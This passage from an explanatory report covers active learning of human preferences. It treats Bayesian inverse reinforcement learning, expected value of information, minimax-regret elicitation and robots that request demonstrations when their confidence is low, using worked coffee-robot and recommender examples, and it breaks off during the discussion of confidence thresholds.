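# Active learning of human preferences and tasks: how robots and other agents choose what to ask

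## Learning what a person wants by asking

Active learning of human preferences is a part of machine learning in which a system chooses what to ask a person to find out what they want. The system may be a household robot, a recommender or any other agent that acts on someone's behalf. Researchers call each question a query, and this report calls the person who answers it the teacher. The subject grew out of active learning, which studies how a learner should pick its own data, and inverse reinforcement learning, which studies how to infer a person's goals from behaviour.

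*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has to carry coffee past someone but does not know how far from people to stay. Its user has shown it the task while paying little attention to how close the mug comes to anyone. The designer cannot simply fix the distance in advance, because people disagree about it. In written answers included in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), one user wanted a knife kept very far away and a fork at half an arm's length. Another did not mind how close spoons came, and stopped minding about knives beyond a certain distance.

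A robot can learn what a person wants by watching them, asking for a demonstration, or offering two paths and asking which is better. Watching requires the least effort from the person, but the evidence may be poor. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user whose demonstrations move past a laptop at widely varying distances. The user may not care about the laptop, or may care a good deal but have been busy keeping the cup upright. The demonstrations look the same either way, and more of them would not help. A question can help because it directs the person's attention to what the robot is unsure about.

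Which questions the robot asks also matters. In simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot that focused its questions on the neglected features outperformed a standard method that also chose its questions, by up to 30.8% when only a few questions were allowed.

### Choosing what to have labelled

In the classic form of active learning, the learner sorts items into classes, and a person supplies the right label for any item the learner asks about. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) distinguishes three settings by where the queries come from, including pool-based and stream-based learning. In pool-based learning, the learner has a large stock of unlabelled items, ranks them all and asks the person about the best one. The coffee robot does this when it searches a bank of stored trajectories (sequences of states and actions, here paths of the arm) for the pair most worth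 showing. In stream-based learning, items arrive one at a time and the learner decides on the spot whether to ask about each one, as a robot would if it could only ask about the person it is about to pass.

In query synthesis, the learner creates the item it asks about, which gives it the widest choice of questions, including nonsensical ones. When Baum and Lang tried this on handwritten characters in 1992, many of the images their learner generated contained no symbol that a person could recognise. This is less of a problem when no person has to read the query. Settles gives the example of a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own yeast experiments, at about a hundredth of the materials cost of experiments chosen at random.

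In any setting, the learner needs an acquisition function, which scores possible queries so that they can be ranked. The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which Settles traces to Lewis and Gale in 1994. The learner asks about the item whose label the current model predicts with the least confidence. With two possible labels, this is the item whose predicted probability is closest to one half. In Settles's test on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, training on thirty posts chosen this way gave 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for thirty chosen at random.

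A robot can learn from fewer labels if it chooses which ones to ask for. Suppose a person has a fixed comfort distance, so that every closer pass is too close and every wider one is fine, and the robot considers the 127 distances from 1 to 127 centimetres. The boundary can then lie in any of 128 places. A passive robot, which gets labels for these distances in random order, needs about 85 on average to locate the boundary exactly, because it must have the labels of the two distances on either side of it. An active robot first asks about 64 centimetres, then about 96 if that is too close or 32 if it is fine. Each answer halves the possibilities, so seven answers locate the boundary (2⁷ = 128).

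Finding the boundary among n distances takes about log₂ n chosen answers, while the number of random answers needed grows in proportion to n. Extending the range to 255 distances means the active robot needs one more answer and the passive robot about 85 more. In Settles's version of this result, getting the error rate below ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels or log(1/ε) chosen ones. Uncertainty sampling produces the same search, because if all positions for the boundary are equally likely, the middle distance has even odds of falling on either side of it.

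This result carries over only partly to harder problems. Settles points out that the example has one dimension, no noise and a threshold that fits the data perfectly. For linear classifiers in general, active learning saves no labels in the worst case. Schein and Ungar found in 2007 that active learning with ordinary logistic regression sometimes needed more labels than random sampling did. People also make mistakes. One wrong answer at 64 centimetres sends the search into the wrong half of the line, and the procedure has no way to correct the error. A learner that questions people therefore needs some model of how they err, and stating that model requires a fuller description of the task than a single distance.

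### Tasks, policies and rewards

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (where the robot, the cup and the people are), a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function R gives each state a number, which defines what it means to do the task well. There is usually also a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

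The value of a policy at a state is the total discounted reward that follows from there on average:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

The action value, or Q-value, is the same total when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ E[V^π(s′)].

Writers put Q∗ for the action value under the best policy. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q∗.

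Suppose the coffee robot is in a doorway and can take two routes to the table. The near route crosses two stretches of floor, one of them right beside the person. The wide route crosses three, none of them close to anybody. Each stretch gives a reward of −1, and the stretch beside the person adds a further −w, where the robot does not know w. The trip is short enough to ignore discounting, so Q∗(near) = −2 − w and Q∗(wide) = −3. The wide route is better by 1 if the person minds the robot passing close by (say w = 2), and the near route is better by 1 if the person does not mind (w = 0).

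Real systems have several such numbers. In their two papers, Merker and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists measured aspects of the state. In the simulated coffee task, the relevant features are the distances to the laptop and the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup is. The robot already has these measurements and has to learn the weights.

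The robot could also copy the person's behaviour without learning a reward. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) describes learning from demonstration as deriving a policy, a mapping from perceived state to behaviour, from a teacher's examples. A learner can fit this mapping directly, as it would fit labels to documents, and often that is enough. But suppose the robot has learned to go left at the doorway, and the person then moves to a chair on the left. If the copied rule ignores where people sit, the robot still goes left, whereas a robot that had learned w could plan again and go right.

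The main argument for inferring rewards is that a reward function can be reused when the agent or its environment changes. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task, since the agent can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that it remains useful when the new agent or its problem differs slightly from the original, for example by having extra states.

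A learned reward carries over to a new place only if the demonstrations determined the parts of it that matter there. If the wide route had also been the shorter one, a competent teacher would have taken it whether w was 0 or 2, and the robot would have learned nothing about w to use in the next kitchen.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave early algorithms for it and identified its central difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell chose a single reward function using heuristics that favour rewards that most clearly distinguish the observed policy from the alternatives.

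Ramachandran and Amir kept the whole set and put probabilities on it. They draw a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain what the teacher does, and conclude that the honest output is a distribution. The learner starts with a prior P(r) over reward functions, observes data D, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D).

The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities after the evidence so far. The term P(D | r) is where the model of the teacher comes in. It gives the probability that someone with reward r would have behaved as this teacher did. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the teacher is trying to maximise reward and follows a policy that does not change over time, so that the probabilities of separate actions multiply. For a single action they use what is now the standard choice, the Boltzmann model:

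P(a | s, r) = exp(βQ∗(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ∗(s, a′)).

The higher β is, the more likely the teacher is to choose better actions, ranging from acting at random at β = 0 to never erring as β approaches infinity.

In the doorway example, the robot assigns equal probability to w = 2 (the person minds) and w = 0 (the person does not). It asks for a demonstration, and the teacher goes wide. With β = 1, someone who minds would go wide with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and someone who does not mind would do so with probability 0.27, so the posterior probability that the person minds is 0.73. With β = 5, the two likelihoods are 0.993 and 0.007, and the same demonstration raises the posterior to 0.993. Repetition can make up for a careless teacher, since a second wide demonstration at β = 1 raises the posterior to 0.88. Unlike the learner in the search on the line, this one can recover from a wrong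 answer, because no answer reduces the probability of any possibility to zero.

The exponential form has a justification beyond convenience. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive it as the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that requires the fewest assumptions, for a person whose choices come on average within some margin ε of the best reward. A larger margin means a smaller β. They also show that the formula applies to many kinds of feedback by changing the set of options. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown, and an answer to "this path or that one?" is a choice between two.

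Ramachandran and Amir tested the inference on randomly generated MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated teachers that were good but not perfect. Their method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. However, the simulated teachers pursued rewards of the kind included in the learner's prior, whereas with human teachers both β and the list of possible rewards may be wrong.

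Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied the second problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a robot arm that holds a cup. In one case, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot could adjust only its weight for distance to the table. With a fixed β, the robot attributed the pushes to the table distance, learned a preference the person did not have, and began to oscillate. The researchers instead infer β along with the reward. When a teacher wanted the cup kept away from the body, and the robot had no feature for that, the posterior spread out over all the rewards and settled on low values of β. Roughly, this means that the robot had no good explanation for the teacher's input, which is better than being confident in a wrong one.

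The laptop case from the beginning is another example. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives every feature its own β, so the probability of a path depends on the products βᵢwᵢ. If βᵢ is close to zero because the person was not attending to feature i, every value of wᵢ fits the data equally well. The data are then equally likely whether the person was inattentive or indifferent to the feature, and Bayes' rule cannot distinguish the two without a new kind of evidence.

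### What the answer is for

Entropy and information gain help in comparing queries. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how uncertain a probability distribution is. Information gain is how much the answer to a query is expected to reduce the entropy of some chosen variable.

Which uncertainty the robot measures matters a good deal. Before the first demonstration, the coffee robot gives even odds to the two values of w, so its entropy about the reward is 1 bit. Its entropy about the teacher's next action is also 1 bit, since near and wide look equally likely. The demonstration provides 0.94 bits of information about the reward when β = 5, 0.16 bits when β = 1, and none when β = 0. Uncertainty sampling applied to the teacher's action scores all three cases the same, because the robot is equally unsure in each what the teacher will do.

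Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how choosing demonstrations by uncertainty about the expert's actions can fail. Their learner chose where in a six-by-six grid a simulated expert should start a demonstration, so as to learn the unknown penalties for mud, water and lava. One corner of the grid was a "jail" that no action could leave. All actions there were equally good, so the expert acted at random. A learner that sought uncertainty about the expert's actions therefore requested demonstrations only from the jail and learned nothing. Choosing starts by information gain about the reward taught the learner more about the reward and produced a better policy than either this rule or random starts.

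Those last two measures went together in that experiment, but they need not. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the average reward under the posterior. At the start, the coffee robot's average w is 1, and the two ways tie at −3. After one wide demonstration at β = 1, the average is 1.46 and the near way scores −3.46, so the robot should go wide. Another demonstration has an expected information gain of about 0.13 bits, so the robot would learn something about the person. But if the teacher goes wide again, the robot should still go wide, and if the teacher goes near, the two ways tie again and going wide is as good as going near. Neither answer can improve the trip, so the value of information, the expected improvement in the decision, is zero.

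That conclusion holds for this kitchen. In another kitchen, where the wide way is half a stretch longer, the robot would choose the near way based on its current beliefs, which give the near way a score of −3.46 and the wide way −3.5. A second demonstration of the wide way in the original kitchen would make the robot choose the wide way in the new one.

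## What a question is worth to a decision

A second demonstration would have taught the coffee robot something about the person without improving the trip. Designers of recommenders and medical decision aids have the same problem when they write a questionnaire. Their systems choose one thing for a user, such as a prenatal test or a hire car, and much of what the user could say about their preferences would not affect that choice. The designers therefore value a question by how much its answer is likely to improve the choice.

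### The value of an answer

Take a recommender that must choose between options A and B for a new user. Three in five users belong to type 1 and the rest to type 2, and the two types value the options differently:

| Option | Type 1 (probability 0.6) | Type 2 (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

Without asking anything, the recommender should choose A, which is worth 6.8 on average. If users could state their type with certainty, those of type 1 would get A and those of type 2 would get B, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, which is 2.4 more than without asking.

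Now suppose users answer correctly only 80% of the time. They say "type 1" with probability 0.56 (0.48 from true type 1 users and 0.08 from mistaken type 2 users), and the recommender should then choose A. They say "type 2" with probability 0.44, and it should choose B. The average is (0.48 × 10 + 0.08 × 2) + (0.12 × 4 + 0.32 × 8) = 8.0, so this less reliable answer adds 1.2.

These gains are the expected value of information, or EVOI. For a query q with possible answers r,

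EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) maxₓ EU(x | r) − maxₓ EU(x),

where EU(x) is the expected utility of option x under the system's current beliefs and EU(x | r) is the same quantity after answer r. EVOI is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer and keep its original choice.

Asking q also takes the user's time and effort, measured by c(q). The expected net gain from asking q before choosing, rather than choosing at once, is EVOI(q) − c(q). Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, accordingly counts a query as worthwhile if its EVOI is greater than c(q). Under the resulting stopping rule, the system asks the question with the largest net gain until no question has a positive one, then makes a recommendation.

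If the 80% question costs 1, the recommender should ask it, for a net gain of 0.2. It should then stop, because a second question of the same reliability, with independent errors, is worth less than it costs after either answer. After the answer "type 1", the probability of type 1 is 0.86. Even a contradictory second answer would only bring it back to 0.6, where A is still the better choice, so the second question is worth nothing. After "type 2", a second question is worth 0.44.

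EVOI and information gain can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose there is also an option C, which users of either type value at 1 or 3 with equal probability. Asking a user which value they give C would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, slightly more than the 0.97 bits removed by a fully reliable answer about the user's type. A learner that maximized information gain would therefore ask about C first. But C is never the best option for any user, so the answer cannot change the choice, and the question's EVOI is zero.

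### Standard gambles and prenatal tests

The example assumes that the recommender knows how much each type of user values each option. Real users find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so decision analysts use the standard gamble, which asks them to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The best possible outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome o in between, the analyst asks whether the person would rather have o for certain or take a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The gamble has expected utility p, so if the person prefers o, its utility to them is above p. In medicine, the analyst might describe a condition and ask whether the person would take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death.

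An analyst usually repeats the question with different values of p until the person switches, then moves on to the next outcome. This takes a long time when there are many outcomes. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, proposed asking only the gambles that matter for the decision. Their system starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it can estimate from earlier patients. It then works in a cycle:

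1. Find the best strategy under the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much utility the patient would lose, on average, if she followed that strategy instead of the one that is truly best for her.
3. Stop if this expected loss is below a threshold.
4. Otherwise ask the gamble with the highest EVOI, update the distribution and start again.

Successive questions can concern different outcomes, and the system never has to find the exact point at which a person switches. The expected utility of a strategy is a weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes, so the system needs only the average utility of each outcome to find the best strategy. Chajewska and her co-authors also prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable p to ask about is one at which two strategies tie, so the system has a finite list of gambles to compare.

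No series of questions can gain more than the expected loss in step 2, because none can do better than reveal the user's preferences completely. In the example with options A and B, this loss is 9.2 − 6.8 = 2.4 at the start, which equals the value of learning the type with certainty. A system can therefore safely stop asking when its expected loss is below the smallest penalty it assigns to asking a question.

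Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on decisions about prenatal diagnosis. A woman could have chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis or no test, and could then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Chorionic villus sampling is more accurate and available earlier but carries a higher risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, yet the usual practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35.

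The researchers had the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. They estimated the prior from four fifths of these functions, tested the system on the rest, and rotated the groups. The model had 108 outcomes. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the system asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations lost 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. The tighter threshold raised the average to 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the loss to 0.001 to 0.015. The largest loss in any single case was 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the tighter one.

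The questions were also fairly easy. People make the most mistakes on gambles near their point of indifference, and the system's first twenty gambles were on average 0.21 away from that point. But the answers in the test came from recorded utilities, so the test shows how few questions the decision required, not how well anxious or tired patients would have answered them.

### Looking more than one question ahead

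EVOI, as defined above, is calculated as if the system will choose immediately after the next answer, so a system that relies on it can stop asking too early. For example, once the user has said "type 1" in answer to the 80% question, one more question of that kind is worth nothing, because even a contradictory answer would leave A ahead. Two contradictory answers would put B ahead, though, and the chance of getting them makes a pair of questions worth 0.34. The recommender needs the second question only if the first answer is "type 2", so it would ask about 1.3 questions on average. This plan is worthwhile if the burden of each question is less than about 0.27, but a system that looks only one question ahead would never start it.

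Boutilier gives a starker example with seven outcomes, six of them arranged in a ring. The user's utility is between 0.9 and 1 for two neighbouring outcomes in the ring and between 0 and 0.1 for the other four, but the system does not know which two the user prefers. It can choose any neighbouring pair and get one of the two at random, or choose the safe seventh outcome, which is worth between 0.7 and 0.8.

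If the system asks nothing, it should choose the safe outcome, which is worth 0.75 on average, because a pair picked blindly is worth only 0.35. If it asks about one outcome in the ring and learns that the user loves it, two pairs are still possible, and choosing one of them is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, slightly less than the safe outcome. If the user does not love it, four pairs remain and a guess is worth even less. No single answer can change the choice, so every question has an EVOI of zero and a system using the one-step method asks nothing. Yet two or three error-free answers would identify the pair, which is worth 0.95. At Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, those questions would cost about 0.05 on average and raise the value of the choice by 0.20.

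The expected loss here starts at 0.20, ten times the penalty for asking a question, so checking it would have shown that there was something worthwhile to learn. EVOI would still not help the system choose its first question.

Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state and acts on a probability distribution over states. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The actions are all the questions and all the final choices. A question costs c(q) and produces an answer, which may be wrong, while a final choice ends the process and gives the user its utility. If P is the system's current distribution and Pᵣ the distribution after answer r, the value of the best plan is

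V(P) = max { maxₓ EU(x, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σᵣ P(r) V(Pᵣ) ] }.

The system stops asking when the first term is at least as large as the second, because choosing now is then at least as good as asking the best question and continuing optimally. Unlike the one-step rule, this rule includes the benefit of later questions in V(Pᵣ).

Computing V is difficult because the possible utility functions and the possible gambles each form a continuum. In a problem with four outcomes, Boutilier's program took more than three hours to compute an approximation, after which it could choose each question in hundredths of a second. The approximation was crude enough that the program often looped or asked nonsensical questions. One-step EVOI is therefore still an attractive approximation, provided the designer knows it can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

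### Choosing without a prior

All of these calculations need a probability for every utility function. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, argue that designers often have no good way to get these probabilities. It is hard to describe the preferences of a wide class of users with a single prior, and the computations usually need approximations that weaken the theoretical case for using a prior. Upper and lower bounds on each utility are easier to obtain.

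With only limits to go on, the system can choose by minimax regret. Let U be the set of utility functions consistent with the user's answers. The maximum regret of an option x is the most that the user could lose by getting x instead of their favourite:

MR(x) = max over u in U and all options y of [u(y) − u(x)].

The system recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a customer values a hatchback at 10 to 16, an estate car at 11 to 13, and a van at 0 to 9. The hatchback's maximum regret is 3, because it could be worth 10 when the estate is worth 13. The estate's is 5, because it could be worth 11 when the hatchback is worth 16. The van's is 16, because it could be worth 0 when the hatchback is worth 16. The system should therefore offer the hatchback, since no other choice could be more than 3 better.

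To improve this guarantee, the system could use a strategy that Boutilier and his co-authors call "halve largest gap", which selects the option whose utility is most uncertain. Here that is the van, with a range of 9, but asking about it would not help because the van cannot be the best option. Their "current solution" strategy considers only the recommended option and the rival that gives it its greatest regret. Of these two, the hatchback has the wider range, so the system asks whether it is worth at least 13. If so, the hatchback is certainly the best choice and regret falls to 0. Otherwise, the system switches to the estate, whose maximum regret is now 2.

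Boutilier and colleagues compared such strategies on simulated customers. In a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations, the current-solution strategy reduced the worst-case regret from 18% of the value of the best option to under 2% in 80 questions, and almost to zero in 160. In a house-buying problem, it reduced regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. The strategy of halving the largest gap did much worse on the rental problem because it asked about cars that did not exist. The researchers acknowledge that most shoppers would tolerate far fewer questions, but they think these numbers are reasonable for high-stakes configuration problems.

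Critics consider minimax regret too cautious because it gives an improbable utility function as much influence as a likely one. Adding a third option can also reverse its ranking of the other two. Boutilier and his co-authors reply that caution matters less when the system can keep asking questions, since a few well-chosen ones often bring the regret close to zero. They also note that some users want a guarantee. Some procurement clients had objected to a recommendation that was only good on average, because they did not want to "leave money on the table".

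Such guarantees depend on accurate answers. Each answer permanently removes part of U, as in the search for a comfort distance on a line, so one mistake can exclude the true utility function. An answer that is right 80% of the time excludes nothing with certainty, so this method has no natural way to use it, even though its EVOI was 1.2.

### Asking about rewards

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extends this method from single choices to policies. The unknowns are the rewards r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The user answers questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", which the system can also present as a standard gamble.

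How much a reward matters to a policy's value depends on how often the policy collects it. Let f(s, a) be how often a policy visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of r(s, a) f(s, a) over all states and actions, and its regret is how far that value falls below the best policy's. Suppose we compare the recommended policy with the policy that would give it the most regret. If neither ever takes a particular action in a particular state, the reward for doing so does not affect the regret between them. The current-solution strategy therefore multiplies the uncertainty about each reward by how often one of these two policies collects it, and asks about the reward with the largest product.

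They tested this on twenty random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and therefore fifty unknown rewards. The strategy found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average and proved a policy optimal in fewer than 100. By the end, it had reduced the total width of the reward ranges only to 67.8% of the original. The strategy of halving the largest gap reduced it to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

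A larger problem, about allocating computing resources to two servers, also needed relatively few questions. It had 900 state-action pairs, and regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The current-solution strategy asked about only 12% of the pairs. When the researchers chose policies by their worst possible value instead of by regret, the questions covered 68% of the pairs and the policies were worse.

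The savings depend on the MDP, since a change in the layout or the available actions could make neglected rewards important. People may also confuse a state's immediate reward with the value of what it leads to. Someone who tells the coffee robot that the doorway is a good place to be may only mean that it is on the way to the table. This confusion will make answers misleading however carefully the system chooses its questions, and Regan and Boutilier leave the problem for later work.

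### What to recommend and what to ask

When an online shop shows several products at once, it is both recommending them and asking a question, since the customer's pick reveals something about their preferences. The shop could choose products that the customer will like or products that will reveal the most. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that these goals are compatible under fairly general conditions, because the best set to recommend is also a best set to ask about.

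If a compromise, D, which both types of user value at 7, is added to options A and B, it becomes the best single recommendation, ahead of A at 6.8 and B at 5.6. But a good set of recommendations covers the different users the system might be serving, and it may leave out the best single option. If the shop can show two products, showing A and B gives an average value of 9.2. Showing D and A, the two best single options, gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, because type 1 users take A and type 2 users take D.

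The proof is short if users always pick their favourite. The value of S as a recommendation is the expected utility of the user's favourite in S. Its value as a question is the expected utility of the best option in the whole catalogue after the user has named that favourite. The value as a question is at least as high, because the system can always recommend the item the user picked.

Suppose we replace each item in S with whatever the system would recommend after a user picked it. In the example, users who pick D over A must be of type 2, so the system would give them B, and the set {D, A} becomes {B, A}. Users who choose from the new set do at least as well as they would by accepting the system's recommendation, since that recommendation is in the set. So every question has a recommendation set at least as valuable, and no question can be worth more than the best recommendation set. Used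 as a question, the best recommendation set is worth exactly this maximum.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, set out the conditions under which the best set of options to recommend is also the best question to ask, and give a matching result for minimax regret. Their theorem applies to questions that ask for the best of k options, and considers only the next question. It still holds if users sometimes choose wrongly, picking each of the less-preferred options with the same small probability, provided the sets may have k items or fewer. If users follow the Boltzmann model, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question, with a limit on the shortfall that was small in practice.

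The result also reduces computation. With 506 products, finding the best question directly took two weeks, while finding the best recommendation set took two days. A greedy method that adds one product at a time took 0.93 seconds, and it has a guarantee on how far it can fall short of the best. Repeating the replacement step from the proof until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, but has no such guarantee.

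*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* shows that, for an agent that plans only one question ahead, no question with k possible answers has a higher expected value of information (EVOI) than the best question of the form "which of these k decisions is best?" This result doesn't account for how hard a question is to answer. Because products can have dozens of attributes, *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) has users compare partial descriptions that mention only a few of them. Finding the best partial comparison is a hard combinatorial problem, so the method uses continuous optimisation.

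### When the prior or the preference is wrong

A wrong prior can lead to poor questions as well as poor recommendations. Suppose the recommender in the first example believes that 90% of users are of type 1, when the true figure is 60%. It then values A at 9.2 and a certain answer about the type at only 0.6. If that answer costs 1, it recommends A without asking, and users get 6.8 on average. If it had asked, they would have got 8.2 on average after subtracting the cost. The recommender would assign the 80% question no value, so it would have no reason to ask it even if it were free. It is also unlikely to discover its mistake, because it doesn't ask the question that would reveal it.

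Chajewska and her co-authors propose estimating the prior from records of similar people. Their experiment gives this some support, since the system usually overestimated how much its recommendations would lose and so tended not to stop too soon. But about forty women are a small basis for a prior over 108 outcomes, and the researchers had to treat the utilities as uncorrelated because they had too little data for anything more complex. Minimax regret avoids this problem but requires limits that hold and answers without errors. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) does not favour either approach in general. In 2006, Boutilier and his co-authors suggested a compromise that uses probabilities to choose the questions and regret to choose the recommendation, so that a poor prior would waste questions without weakening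 the guarantee.

A more basic objection is that there may be no settled preference to discover. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge evidence from behavioural economics that people often construct their preferences while deciding. Medical researchers have similarly found that the utilities they obtain from standard gambles depend on the order in which they try the probabilities, and that different elicitation methods give very different results for the same person.

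The formula for the expected value of information (EVOI) compares the best choice before and after an answer under a single utility function, which the answer helps to reveal. If the question changes that function, the formula evaluates the two choices by different standards, and the difference between them no longer measures the user's gain. Two sequences of questions could also lead the same person to different recommendations, each well supported by the answers.

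Viappiani and Boutilier reply that helping people form preferences is an important job for a recommender, but that the system must still find out what those preferences are, whether people constructed them or already had them. They add that their method asks for comparisons rather than numbers and allows for errors. This defence is reasonable when a preference settles after some thought, but weaker when the wording or order of the questions determines where it settles, because a model of random errors treats such shifts as noise around a fixed utility function. Boutilier's POMDP could in principle represent a utility function that changes over time, which he lists as a problem for later work. The designer would then need to know how each question changes the person, and to decide whether the utility function before or after the interview should count.

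## Asking for a demonstration when confidence is low

A robot that copies its teacher's behaviour instead of learning a reward can also choose what to ask. Its query is always a request for the right action in its current state. It passes through thousands of states and cannot ask about them all, so it has to decide in each one whether to act or ask. Most systems estimate how reliable the robot's next action is, and the robot asks when this confidence is low and acts otherwise.

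### Sharing control of a robot dog

Grollman and Jenkins (2007) built an early system of this kind, Dogged Learning, and used it to teach a Sony Aibo, a robot dog, behaviours such as mimicry and ball seeking. Grollman (2010), in *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, sets out the procedure, which repeats with every new reading from the robot's sensors:

1. The learned policy proposes an action and gives a confidence between 0% and 100%.
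2. The teacher, who sees only what the robot's sensors report, may supply an action by remote control. An action from the teacher has a confidence of 100%, and silence has 0%.
3. A default controller, which stops the robot, has a fixed confidence of 10%.
4. The robot carries out the action with the highest confidence.
5. If that action did not come from the learned policy, the robot learns from it.

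The teacher can take over at any moment. If the teacher does nothing and the policy's confidence is below 10%, the robot stops and requests a demonstration. Lights on the Aibo's back show its confidence, so the teacher can step in before the robot stops.

The Aibo's actions were continuous quantities such as walking speeds and joint angles, so its policy was a regression, a function fitted to pairs of sensor readings and actions. The first experiments used locally weighted projection regression, which joins many small local fits. With more complex soccer skills, it became hard to decide how many local fits to use and to keep enough training data in memory. Grollman and Jenkins, in *Learning Robot Soccer from Demonstration*, therefore switched to a sparse Gaussian process. This method predicts an action by combining the actions from remembered states, giving similar states more influence.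 It also gives a variance for each prediction:

σ²(x) = 1 + σᵥ² − kᵀC⁻¹k.

Here k lists the similarity of the current state x to each remembered state, C holds the similarities among the remembered states plus the noise, and σᵥ² is the variance of the noise in the teacher's actions. A low predictive variance means high confidence. Suppose the robot remembers one state and σᵥ² is 0.01, the value used on the Aibo. If the robot is in that state, the similarity is 1 and the predictive variance is 1.01 − 1/1.01 ≈ 0.02. If it is in a completely different state, the similarity is 0 and the predictive variance is 1.01.

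To keep up with the robot, the method had to learn and predict about 30 times a second, which limited its memory to 900 data points, or roughly 30 seconds of experience. Within this limit, the Aibo learned to walk, trap a ball under its chin, and find and approach a ball. One author did all the teaching, by switching a hand-written control program on and off, and judged success by watching. Grollman writes in his thesis that he had "not rigorously analyzed" Dogged Learning. The experiments show that a real robot can share control in this way, but they do not measure how many demonstrations sharing control saves.

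The Aibo at first failed to learn the complete task of approaching the ball and then trapping it. Its sensor readings were sometimes the same whether it was looking for the ball or trapping it, although the two stages required different actions. It succeeded only after the researchers added a variable indicating which stage it was in. Low confidence could not have revealed the problem, because the variance formula includes the states in which the teacher acted but not the actions the teacher chose. Contradictory demonstrations in one state therefore make the robot more confident there.

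### Unfamiliar states and ambiguous states

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) use separate tests for unfamiliar and ambiguous states. A state is unfamiliar if it is unlike any that the teacher has demonstrated, and ambiguous if the teacher has taken different actions in states that look alike to the robot. The robot chooses from a fixed set of actions, so its policy is a classifier that assigns each state to an action and reports a confidence. The robot acts only if the tests find the state neither unfamiliar nor ambiguous.

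The test for unfamiliar states measures the distance from the current state to the nearest demonstrated one. The robot asks for a demonstration when this distance is at least three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour. If that average is 2 units, for example, the robot asks whenever it is at least 6 units from every demonstrated state. The classifier's confidence cannot replace this test, because if the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where the robot has no experience.

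For ambiguous states, the robot compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold. Earlier systems, including Dogged Learning, used one fixed value chosen by hand. Chernova and Veloso illustrate how this fails:

- When two actions occupy clearly separate regions, a threshold can be too strict. In their example, the classifier labelled every point correctly, but the robot would still have asked about 28% of them.
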